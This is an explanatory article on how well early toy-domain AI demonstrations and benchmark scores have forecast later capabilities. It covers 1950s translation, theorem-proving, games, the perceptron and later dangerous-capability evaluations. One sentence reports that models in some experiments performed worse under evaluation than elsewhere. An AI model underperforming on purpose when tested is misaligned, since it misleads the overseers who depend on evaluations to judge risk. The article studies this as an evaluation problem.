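# How well early toy-domain successes have predicted later AI capabilities

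## What a small success can show about later capabilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has relied on small problems since it began in the 1950s. Researchers who wanted a machine to translate, reason or see started with a few hundred words, a board game or a table of blocks. When a program succeeded, they and others often forecast how soon machines would manage the full task. Many of the predicted dates were decades too early. Some sceptics were also wrong, as machines did things they had confidently placed far out of reach. The reliability of such predictions now matters in practice because AI companies and governments use small tests to judge whether a system is close to abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

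### Toy domains and benchmarks

A toy domain is a task made small or clean enough to study, such as a 250-word vocabulary, a board game or a short puzzle with a known answer. Such a task is easy to set up, success is easy to judge, and another laboratory can repeat the trial and compare results. Chess has all of these advantages, which running a hospital lacks. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a rating system puts every player on one scale. The drawback of a toy domain is that whoever simplifies the task may leave out the part that makes the full task hard.

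A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks are toy domains, while others contain thousands of problems from professional work. Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that a benchmark stands in for performance in the world because nobody can test a system on every input it will meet. Nguyen's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few people need a machine to sort pictures into ImageNet's categories, but a high score was valued as evidence that a system could handle other pictures and other visual tasks. The score is evidence of this only if the system never saw the test items in training and has learned the intended concept, which is hard to guarantee. Nguyen cites a study in which image classifiers recognised cows far more readily on grass than on a beach.

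Benchmarks also wear out. Saturation is the point at which scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into a calculation. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The resulting ratio, R, goes into the formula exp(−R²), which gives an index between 0 and 1. Take a test of 2,500 questions on which the best system scores 95% and the fifth 93%. The index is about 0.84, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth system scores 80%, the index falls below 0.01. (The calculation uses the square root of the number of questions, here 50, so that sheer size does not make a benchmark look fresh.)

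By this measure, Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, and more often in the older ones. They distinguish saturation from two other situations. Systems that tie at a low score have stagnated, and a new method may separate them again. Systems that match human scores may still differ measurably from one another.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, is an example of a saturated benchmark. Several leading models have scored above 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers may also leave out a test for reasons other than saturation. Someone who followed only MMLU would have seen progress stop while the systems kept improving.

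### How well a score predicts anything else

Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts an outcome outside the test. A university entrance exam has it if applicants with higher marks go on to do better in their courses. AI researchers have seldom checked their own tests this carefully. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that few, if any, benchmarks have an established link to the concept they are supposed to measure.

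*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether scores on four well-known benchmarks of everyday common sense help predict results on eight other tasks that ought to draw on the same knowledge. The study covered 23 models from six families. It predicted results for a family left out of the fitting and checked whether the commonsense scores improved on predictions from model size and more general tests alone. The scores helped consistently with two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about physical events in short stories. On some other tasks, the gain was smaller or depended on the measure. The scores were of little use for predicting results on sarcasm and speakers' emotions.

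Some of the study's eight tasks had only a few dozen items, and all were multiple-choice, so the study measured how well one test predicts another. Predicting behavior in ordinary use from a test is harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

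This matters most for dangerous capabilities, those that could cause large-scale harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and the development of new AI systems. The harms it covers are on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies have since adopted similar ideas in their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for instance, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

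Small tests are often the only ones available before an AI system causes harm, because nobody can responsibly test whether a system can build a weapon by letting it build one. Researchers therefore use practice hacking puzzles, biology questions and short programming tasks to judge whether a system could carry out cyberattacks, develop biological weapons or automate AI research.

### From the small task to the large one

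An early signal is a success in a toy domain or on a small benchmark that someone takes as evidence of what AI will do later. The usual reasoning is that because a system can do the small task, AI will soon do the large one. Naval engineers can estimate a ship's drag by towing a small hull through a water tank because they know how drag changes with size and speed. In AI, we often don't know how performance on a small task relates to performance on a large one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that even inferring performance on unseen data of the same sort from a benchmark score requires supporting assumptions. Inferring success on a large task from success on a small one requires at least three more assumptions.

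A small success is better evidence of a later capability when the larger task differs only in amount. A program that adds up ten invoices can add up ten thousand because the job is the same. But a program that can answer questions about blocks on a table may not be able to answer questions about a family quarrel, which require knowledge of things like jealousy or money. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, calls overlooking this difference the "first-step fallacy" and lists it among four common errors in AI forecasting.

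**The method must still work at the larger size.** Suppose a program plans a delivery round by trying every possible order of stops. Five stops give 120 orders. Twenty stops give about 2.4 billion billion, which would take some 77 years to check at a billion orders a second, and twenty-five stops would take roughly 490 million years. The task is of the same kind, but a faster computer hardly helps. Other methods improve steadily as they grow. Researchers try to establish this by measurement using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or computation.

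**The missing resources will arrive.** These may be faster computers, more data, money or years of skilled work. How near the later capabilities are depends mostly on this condition, because a sound method may lack the resources it needs for a long time. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most current AI, had existed since the 1970s. They became prominent only around 2010, once researchers had huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

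A sceptic who dismisses an early success also relies on assumptions. Anyone who says the large task is far off must believe both that the present method will fail at it and that nobody will soon find a better one, and the second is difficult to know.

### Four questions and four outcomes

The same four questions make it possible to compare a translation program from 1954 with a language model from 2026:

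- What did the system do, on what material and with how much help?
- What did people forecast from it, and for what date?
- What happened, and after what lag? The lag is the time between the success in the toy domain and the real-world capability that it supposedly announced.
- Did the same method get there?

The answer to the question about method largely determines how much credit the early success deserves. For example, suppose that in 1990 a laboratory demonstrates a program that takes telephone bookings for one restaurant. Its programmers have written rules for 200 phrases, and it handles 19 out of 20 calls. The laboratory's director forecasts that within ten years such programs will handle any call to a city council's switchboard.

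| Outcome | What happens at the switchboard | Value of the restaurant program as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right and on time | By 2000 a version with many more rules handles the calls. | It was a good guide to both the ability and the date. |
| Right but late | The rules do the job in 2015, after programmers have spent far longer on them than anyone planned. | It was a good guide to the method and a poor one to the date. The lag is 25 years. |
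| Reached by another method | In 2023 a program that learned from recorded conversations handles the calls, without any of the old rules. | It showed that the problem was worth attempting, and little about what would solve it. |
| Not reached so far | In 2026 no program can handle the calls. | It has had no confirmation, though that could change. |

If a new method reached the capability by 2000, the case would still belong under "reached by another method", because the director's reason for predicting that date would have been wrong. Deciding what counts as the same method takes some judgement. A program with the same design and a thousand times more data clearly counts, unlike one that replaces written rules with learned ones, but real cases often fall in between.

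### What exactly the forecaster predicted

AI forecasters may predict a benchmark score, a real-world ability, or an effect on society, and they can be right about one and wrong about another. The director's program might reach 95% on recorded calls and then fail on live ones, where people mumble and change their minds. Or it might handle live calls well, but the council might keep its telephone staff because residents prefer them.

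Scores are the easiest of the three to forecast, at least where a long record exists. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward and extended the line, correctly predicting that a machine would surpass the world champion in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception to a generally poor record. It suggests that other forecasters may have done worse because their targets, such as machine intelligence in general, were much vaguer and had no agreed measure. Effects on society involve further unknowns. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's projection that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation concerned what machines might be able to do, but whether employers automate those jobs also depends on wages, law and customers.

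People confuse one target with another without noticing, and benchmark names make this easier. Mitchell describes how, after systems passed the human score on tests with names such as "reading comprehension", one headline read "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". The scores were real, but the tests covered only a narrow part of reading, and many of them let a system find the right answer through statistical shortcuts. People can make the same mistake with dangerous capabilities. A model solving practice hacking puzzles, a model becoming able to break into a well-defended company, and a rise in losses from cyberattacks are separate events that may be years apart.

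### The cost of being wrong in either direction

A false alarm wastes effort on safeguards that nobody needs yet, and it reduces trust. The field has lost trust before. After the optimism of the 1980s collapsed, Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications. Warnings can lose credibility as promises can, and officials who have sat through several false alarms will probably give the next one less attention.

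Policymakers who miss an early signal have no time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Low scores can also mislead, since models in some experiments have performed worse under evaluation than they did elsewhere.

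Given harms on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues describe, a missed signal would usually do more damage than a false alarm. That supports warning early, but hardly at every solved puzzle. Google tries to manage the trade-off with "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up and this safety buffer becomes too small, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. The right size for the buffer depends on how much time normally passes between a solved practice puzzle and a real attack. If the lag is two years, an alert at the puzzle stage leaves time to strengthen defences, but if it is two months, the alert comes too late for most of them.

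## The first demonstrations and the forecasts made from them, 1954 to 1965

Like the invented restaurant program, the earliest famous case had a few hundred words, hand-written rules and a forecast with a date. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed each sentence in Latin letters, and a printer produced the English almost at once. *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints the next day's front-page New York Times story. Over the following eleven years, researchers presented programs that proved theorems, solved puzzles, played board games and sorted simple patterns, and many people forecast much larger achievements from them.

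### Translation with six rules

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, went to a conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came home convinced that the field needed a practical experiment. His colleague Paul Garvin did the linguistics, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. Their dictionary held 250 items, some whole words and others only stems or endings, and six rules served as the grammar. They prepared more than 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry and about 20 on subjects such as law, geometry and military affairs.

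In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) explains how the program worked. Each dictionary item had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code selected the rule to apply. The other two were flags the program could check when applying a rule to a neighbouring item. The table traces the program's translation of a sentence the reporters particularly liked, about measuring angles. The last column, read from top to bottom, gives the program's English.

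| Russian item | English choices | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, or angle | Whether the next item had flag 221 or 222. It had 222, which meant the second choice. | angle |
| -a | of, or nothing | Whether the item before had flag 23. It did not, which meant the first choice, placed in front. | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Nothing | is determined |
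| otnoshyenyi- | relation, or the relation | Whether part of the next word had flag 25. It did, which meant the second choice. | the relation |
| -yem | by, or nothing | Flag 23 before it: absent | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of, or nothing | Flag 23 before the ending: absent | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of, or nothing | Flag 23 before the ending: absent | of arc |
| k | to, or for | Flag 221 or 222 on the next item. It had 221, which meant the first choice. | to |
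| radyius- | radius | Nothing | radius |
| -u | to, or nothing | Flag 23 before it: present on "k", which meant the second choice | (nothing) |

The Russian words for angle and coal share a stem in this spelling but take different endings. Garvin gave the ending "-a" a number that led to "angle", and the program chose "angle" by finding that number, without dealing with the word's meaning.

The restrictions were severe. The rules looked only at adjacent items and chose between at most two English equivalents. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Garvin avoided most of the trouble with Russian verbs by storing forms such as "is determined" whole. Hutchins judges that with a larger dictionary the program could have handled more chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But the sentences on other subjects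 depended on codes that Garvin had designed for the occasion. These sentences most impressed the journalists, so the public's impression came from the part of the demonstration least likely to extend to new text.

Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected to have a computer designed specially for translation within the same period. The New York Herald Tribune reported another estimate, possibly Dostert's own, that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

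In that estimate, the vocabulary grows 80-fold but the number of rules only about 17-fold. Each rule would therefore have had to cover more words than in the demonstration and work on ordinary Russian, with all the constructions that Garvin had left out. The experiment gave no support for this, because it had been run at only one size and nobody knew how fast the number of rules would grow with the vocabulary. Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The comparison was modest about the machine, but it boldly implied that the method would lead to useful translation, as the Wrights' approach had led to useful aircraft.

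Georgetown received a large grant in June 1956, with money from the Central Intelligence Agency, and assigned more than twenty researchers to work on Russian. The researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The three-to-five-year deadline passed without the systems Dostert had forecast. Good general-purpose machine translation came decades later, from programs that learned from huge collections of translated text, so the case belongs under "reached by another method".

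### Theorems, with and without rules of thumb

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, of the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, chose a task that looked harder. Their 1956 program, Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems came from its opening part, which deals only with statements built with words such as "not", "or" and "if".

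The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. It first checked whether it could get that statement from an axiom or an earlier theorem by replacing some letters with others. If that failed, it looked for a known result of the form "if A, then B", where B was the target, and tried to prove A. For a target of the form "if A, then C", it could also find a known result "if A, then B" and try to prove "if B, then C". These steps soon created too many new targets to manage, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search without guaranteeing success. One heuristic was to consider only known theorems that resembled the target in structure.

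The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the printed one, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and stopped without proving theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes.

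The logician Hao Wang then proved all 52 by a different route. As Wang (1960), in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, describes it, the program takes a statement apart one logical connective at a time. Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program handles it in four lines:

1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

A line is true if at least one statement to the right of the arrow holds whenever every statement to the left holds. Moving a statement across the arrow removes a "not", which gives lines 2 and 3. A comma can replace "or" on the right, which gives line 4. P is now on both sides of the arrow, so the line must be true, and so must the theorem. Every step removes a connective, so the process always ends. If it ends with a line that has no letter on both sides, the program has found a counterexample.

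An IBM 704 did this for all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, most of it spent reading cards and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds and theorem 2.31 about six. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written that one kind of automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife" and had picked a particularly inefficient procedure for the comparison.

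Wang admitted that the comparison was in one way unfair, because Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted to find out how people solve problems for which no procedure exists. But this aim makes their choice of theorems matter more. Success on problems that a mechanical procedure could finish in seconds was weak evidence that rules of thumb would work where no such procedure was available.

Wang's score also had limits. No procedure is certain to finish on every statement in the larger logic that mathematicians need. Another of his programs still proved about 85% of the more than 150 theorems in the next five chapters of *Principia*, but the book was an easier test than it looked. Wang found to his surprise that all of these theorems belong to a simple part of that logic, where a procedure does always finish.

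Another of Wang's programs, which bears directly on later forecasts of machine discovery, built 14,000 statements in an hour, tested them and kept about 1,000 as theorems worth having. Wang called the result disappointing because the program was far better at proving theorems than at recognising which were trivial. He expected machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future" but gave no date. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* reported that in lectures in July 1960 he described the results as "slight so far, but better than I expected".

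### A general solver and a geometry machine

Newell, Shaw and Simon next tried to build a program whose method would work across different subjects. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes the result, the General Problem Solver, which used a method they called means-ends analysis. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked up an action that reduced differences of that kind. If it couldn't yet take that action, it made removing the obstacle a new goal and repeated the process. Someone who wants to hang a picture, finds no hammer and goes to borrow one is reasoning in the same way.

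The program solved puzzles such as the missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The puzzle annoys people because at one point they have to bring two passengers back. Yet it has only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible situations, counting the number of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank and the side where the boat is, and several of these are illegal. Someone also had to supply the program with the list of differences and the actions that reduce them. That list takes a few lines for a river puzzle, but nobody knew how to write one for a sick-leave policy, which Simon used as an example of a problem without clear structure.

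Newell and Simon were careful at first. In 1961 they called the program a "rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Simon soon wrote more boldly that rules of thumb were the core of human problem-solving and that the mystery of intuition was beginning to dissolve. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique written for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compares those claims with a December 1962 paper in which Newell listed the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most remained unsolved to some extent.

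Herbert Gelernter of IBM built a program for school geometry in 1959. It too worked backwards from the goal, and it used a diagram much as a pupil does. If two angles were plainly unequal in the figure, the program did not try to prove them equal. It became known for its proof that the base angles of a triangle with two equal sides are equal. Schoolbook proofs usually add a line down the middle. Gelernter's program instead compared the triangle with its mirror image. The two equal sides change places and the base stays as it is, so the triangle matches its reflection and the angles must be equal.

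W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed this proof. Dreyfus looked it up and found it attributed to Pappus, who lived around the year 300. The program did find the proof on its own, a fair achievement in 1959, but this was not evidence that machines had overtaken mathematicians.

Gelernter's own forecast, published in 1960, looked unusually few years ahead. He wrote that three years earlier most people had thought the geometry machine would not exist by 1960, and that now hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. Dreyfus later reported that 1963 had passed without any such result. The sceptics' mistake about geometry was little evidence about number theory, where there is no figure to rule out false leads and a search can go on for ever,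 though it is easy to see why Gelernter was encouraged by it.

### Checkers and chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed chess as a research problem before any program could play it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he granted that a solution might have no practical importance but hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for similar problems of greater significance. Some of the young researchers who followed went further, believing that to understand great chess playing was to understand the core of human thought. Most forecasts from games in this period depend on that belief, which nobody had tested.

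The best of the early game programs, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM, played checkers (draughts). It looked several moves ahead and scored the possible positions, assuming that each side would choose its best move. The score was a weighted sum of features that Samuel had listed, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. The program learned the weights by playing against a copy of itself and comparing two scores for the same position, one calculated directly and one calculated by looking ahead. If the direct score was high and the look-ahead score was low, the program lowered the weights of the features that had raised the direct score. It also stored positions that came up often, which saved time and let it search deeper.

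*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a checkers program could play better than the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The program later won a game against a former Connecticut champion, which gave an inflated idea of its strength. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a greatly improved program as "still unable to outplay checker masters".

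In a one-sentence forecast that set no date, Samuel wrote that the principles of learning he had verified were "of course, applicable to many other situations". This has held up better than any other forecast of those years. Programs that learn to evaluate positions by playing against themselves later mastered much harder games, though they needed several decades and far larger machines.

Chess has too many lines of play to search completely. A position offers about 30 legal moves and a game lasts some 80 half-moves (one player's turn each), so a complete search would cover about 30 to the 80th power lines, a number with 119 digits. This very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger is called combinatorial explosion. Even four half-moves give 810,000 lines. Alex Bernstein's 1957 IBM program considered only seven plausible moves at each turn, which cut that to 2,401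 lines, at the risk of discarding the best move at the start.

In 1956, a Los Alamos group's chess program beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. Bernstein's program played on the full board and produced what Newell, Shaw and Simon called two "passable amateur games". Their own program followed in 1958, and they described it as good in the opening but not yet fully debugged. In its last official game, in October 1960, it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. They later rated all three programs mediocre and about equal.

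By then other people were describing chess machines that did not exist. Dreyfus reports that in 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener said chess machines would answer a master's moves with textbook moves up to some point in the middle game, and that the philosopher Michael Scriven, at the same symposium, called machines "already capable of a good game". Each speaker had left out a qualification rather than lied, and the weak program's developers, who knew how it was losing, did not correct them in print. Dreyfus was a little hard on the field when he wrote in 1965 that chess programs had hardly improved in nine years, because a program built at MIT in 1962 sometimes did well against quite good players who started without their queen.

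### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron to learn from its errors instead of following rules he had written. A perceptron receives signals from light-sensitive cells, multiplies each signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. In the form of the learning rule that became standard, the weights change only after a wrong answer. The trainer adds the input signals to the weights if the perceptron fails to fire when it should, and subtracts them if it fires when it shouldn't.

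Suppose a perceptron should fire only for marks on the right half of a card. It has one cell for each half, with starting weights of 0.6 for the left and −0.3 for the right, and it fires when the total is above zero. A mark on the left gives 0.6, so the perceptron fires wrongly, and the learning rule lowers the left weight by 1, to −0.4. A mark on the right gives −0.3, so the perceptron fails to fire, and the rule raises the right weight by 1, to 0.7. The perceptron now classifies both cards correctly. Mathematicians later proved that the rule always finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections, if such weights exist.

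In July 1958 the US Navy, which paid for Rosenblatt's research on the perceptron, invited reporters to watch a demonstration of a simple task. Rosenblatt had not yet built a perceptron, so an IBM 704 simulated one. The computer received cards marked on the left or on the right, and after about 50 trials it began to tell them apart. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the device to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to the newspaper, a first version that could read and write would take about a year and cost $100,000, and later ones would recognise people and translate speech.

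The perceptron forecast rested on less evidence than any other of the period, and its one-year date was absurd. Yet networks of adjustable weights now do recognise faces and translate speech. These networks have many layers of adjustable weights where the 1958 machine had one, and researchers had to invent another way to train them, so it is debatable whether they use the same method. The perceptron was certainly closer to what eventually worked than Garvin's codes were. Anyone who had ranked these projects in 1960 by the quality of their results would have put the perceptron near the bottom, well below the Logic Theorist, and would have picked the wrong line of research.

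### Simon's four predictions

Simon gave the best-known forecasts of the decade in an address after a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958) published the address as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the argument. Simon told an audience of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and management, that there were now machines that think, learn and create. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a computer that designed small electric motors to order, a "pretty fair" checkers player and a machine at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint. He warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few", then gave four predictions for the next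 ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing. | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. | No program had done so by 1967. AI systems have since done it by other methods. |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value. | Simon named neither the critics nor the standard, so the result is open to argument. |
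| Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. | Some psychologists took up computer models, but most theories did not take this form. |

Simon added, without giving a year, that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarised him as complaining that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

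Dreyfus reports that in 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the predictions about theorems and music and added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power still missing. They based this on their experience with logic and chess. But extrapolation requires a series of measurements, and they had one result on 52 easy theorems and one chess program with bugs. Russell and Norvig's later forecast of the chess date worked because they had 30 years of ratings to extend. In 1958 nobody had a trend to work from, so "moderate" reflected Newell, Shaw and Simon's confidence rather than anything they had measured.

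### How strong the optimism was

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) argue in *AI prediction case study 1* that such hopes were less foolish than they now look. They examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers, among them Shannon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. The organisers had repeatedly turned hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers already did arithmetic that only gifted people could manage, and nobody yet had good reason to suspect that understanding a sentence would be harder. A careful reader could still have noticed that the successes so far might have been the easy ones, and that an IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of fast memory.

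Other forecasts from the period were not based on small successes. I. J. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by" one and a half, if it came within a century at all. That means between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start to design better machines in 1978. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years, so in eleven years the expected wait had grown from 20 years to 24. Good thought the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". He had seen that skill at games might be irrelevant, but his dates were still too early.

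Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI predictions to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. For example, people quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but almost nobody quotes what comes next, where Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of unstructured problem-solving.

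Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon was predicting human-level machines, but the argument is only partly persuasive. Comparative advantage depends on how efficiently someone does a job relative to their other options, so people could keep it even if machines could do everything. The rest of the passage therefore makes Simon's forecast about employment much milder but doesn't change his technical claim or its date of 1980.

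The case for a correction is stronger with Minsky. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and circulated a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that could barely get along a straight corridor, could roam the moon for months without instructions, and it called Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, recalled that the team had demonstrated nothing to Darrach because they were changing computers. The quotation shouldn't count as evidence. Minsky's published forecasts were also optimistic. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved"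 within a generation.

Some researchers were more cautious. In 1961 Shannon said that efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would require some primitive notion of meaning, and that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. Both judgements were sound. But he also expected remarkable advances in heuristic programs in ten or twenty years. When Minsky bet at a 1961 panel that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Dreyfus and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel went further and questioned the methods themselves.

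Most early AI publications contain no forecast of human-level machines, so the surviving quotations come mainly from people who wanted to make one. The first survey dates from 1972, when optimism had already faded. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer. Muehlhauser also tried to guess what he would have believed at the time. He might well have shared the optimism if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. He thinks more than 40 hours of study would probably have brought him closer to Shannon and Pierce's views, though he concedes that hindsight makes it hard to be sure.

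## Why the early demonstrations did not grow, 1960 to 1988

The dates given in the first forecasts began to arrive in the 1960s. Researchers had better computers and more money than in 1954, and their programs improved, but hardly any grew into the systems people had expected. Most of the obstacles had been there from the start, but the demonstrations were too small to reveal them.

### The cost of looking further ahead

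Combinatorial explosion is the easiest of these obstacles to put in numbers. An ordinary chess position has an estimated 30 to 35 legal moves. At 35, looking four half-moves ahead means checking 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 lines of play, or about 1.5 million. Looking eight ahead means checking about 2.3 trillion. A computer that checked a million lines a second, far more than any machine of the time could, would finish the shorter search in 1.5 seconds and the longer one in 26 days.

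A faster computer lets a chess program search only slightly deeper. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a thousandfold gain in speed adds slightly less than two half-moves (log 1,000 ÷ log 35). Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, takes seven as a plausible number of moves per position in checkers, where the same gain adds about three and a half. This is probably part of the reason Samuel's checkers program looked so much stronger than the chess programs of its day, though Papert also credits Samuel's years of dedicated work.

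These figures apply to exhaustive search, but a program need not search exhaustively. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that another move loses the queen to one of the opponent's replies. It can reject the second move at once, because checking more replies could only make that move look worse. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. If the program tries the best moves first, searching eight half-moves ahead requires about 3 million final positions instead of 2.3 trillion. The work still grows exponentially, but the program can search up to twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

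Other shortcuts, such as Bernstein's seven plausible moves, risked missing the best move. Newell suggested in 1955 that a chess program should occasionally look for queen sacrifices at random. Dreyfus objected that a good player looks for a sacrifice when the position calls for one, and that nobody had found rules of thumb for recognising such positions.

The missionaries and cannibals puzzle has only 32 possible situations, so good and bad methods both finish quickly. Solving it shows that a method works at that size, but it helps very little in forecasting how the method will perform when each further step multiplies the work.

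### What a translator knows about pens

Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation almost from the beginning. In June 1952 he was probably the only person spending more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the field employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full-time and cost about $3 million a year. He visited nearly all the main American groups that autumn. Most had accepted by then, some very reluctantly, that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not near, but he thought the field's early progress had misled many researchers.

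*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) reports that researchers had solved many problems quickly, and that many of them came to feel a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. People naturally start with what they can do, so the speed of early progress is little guide to the speed of later progress, and may even mislead.

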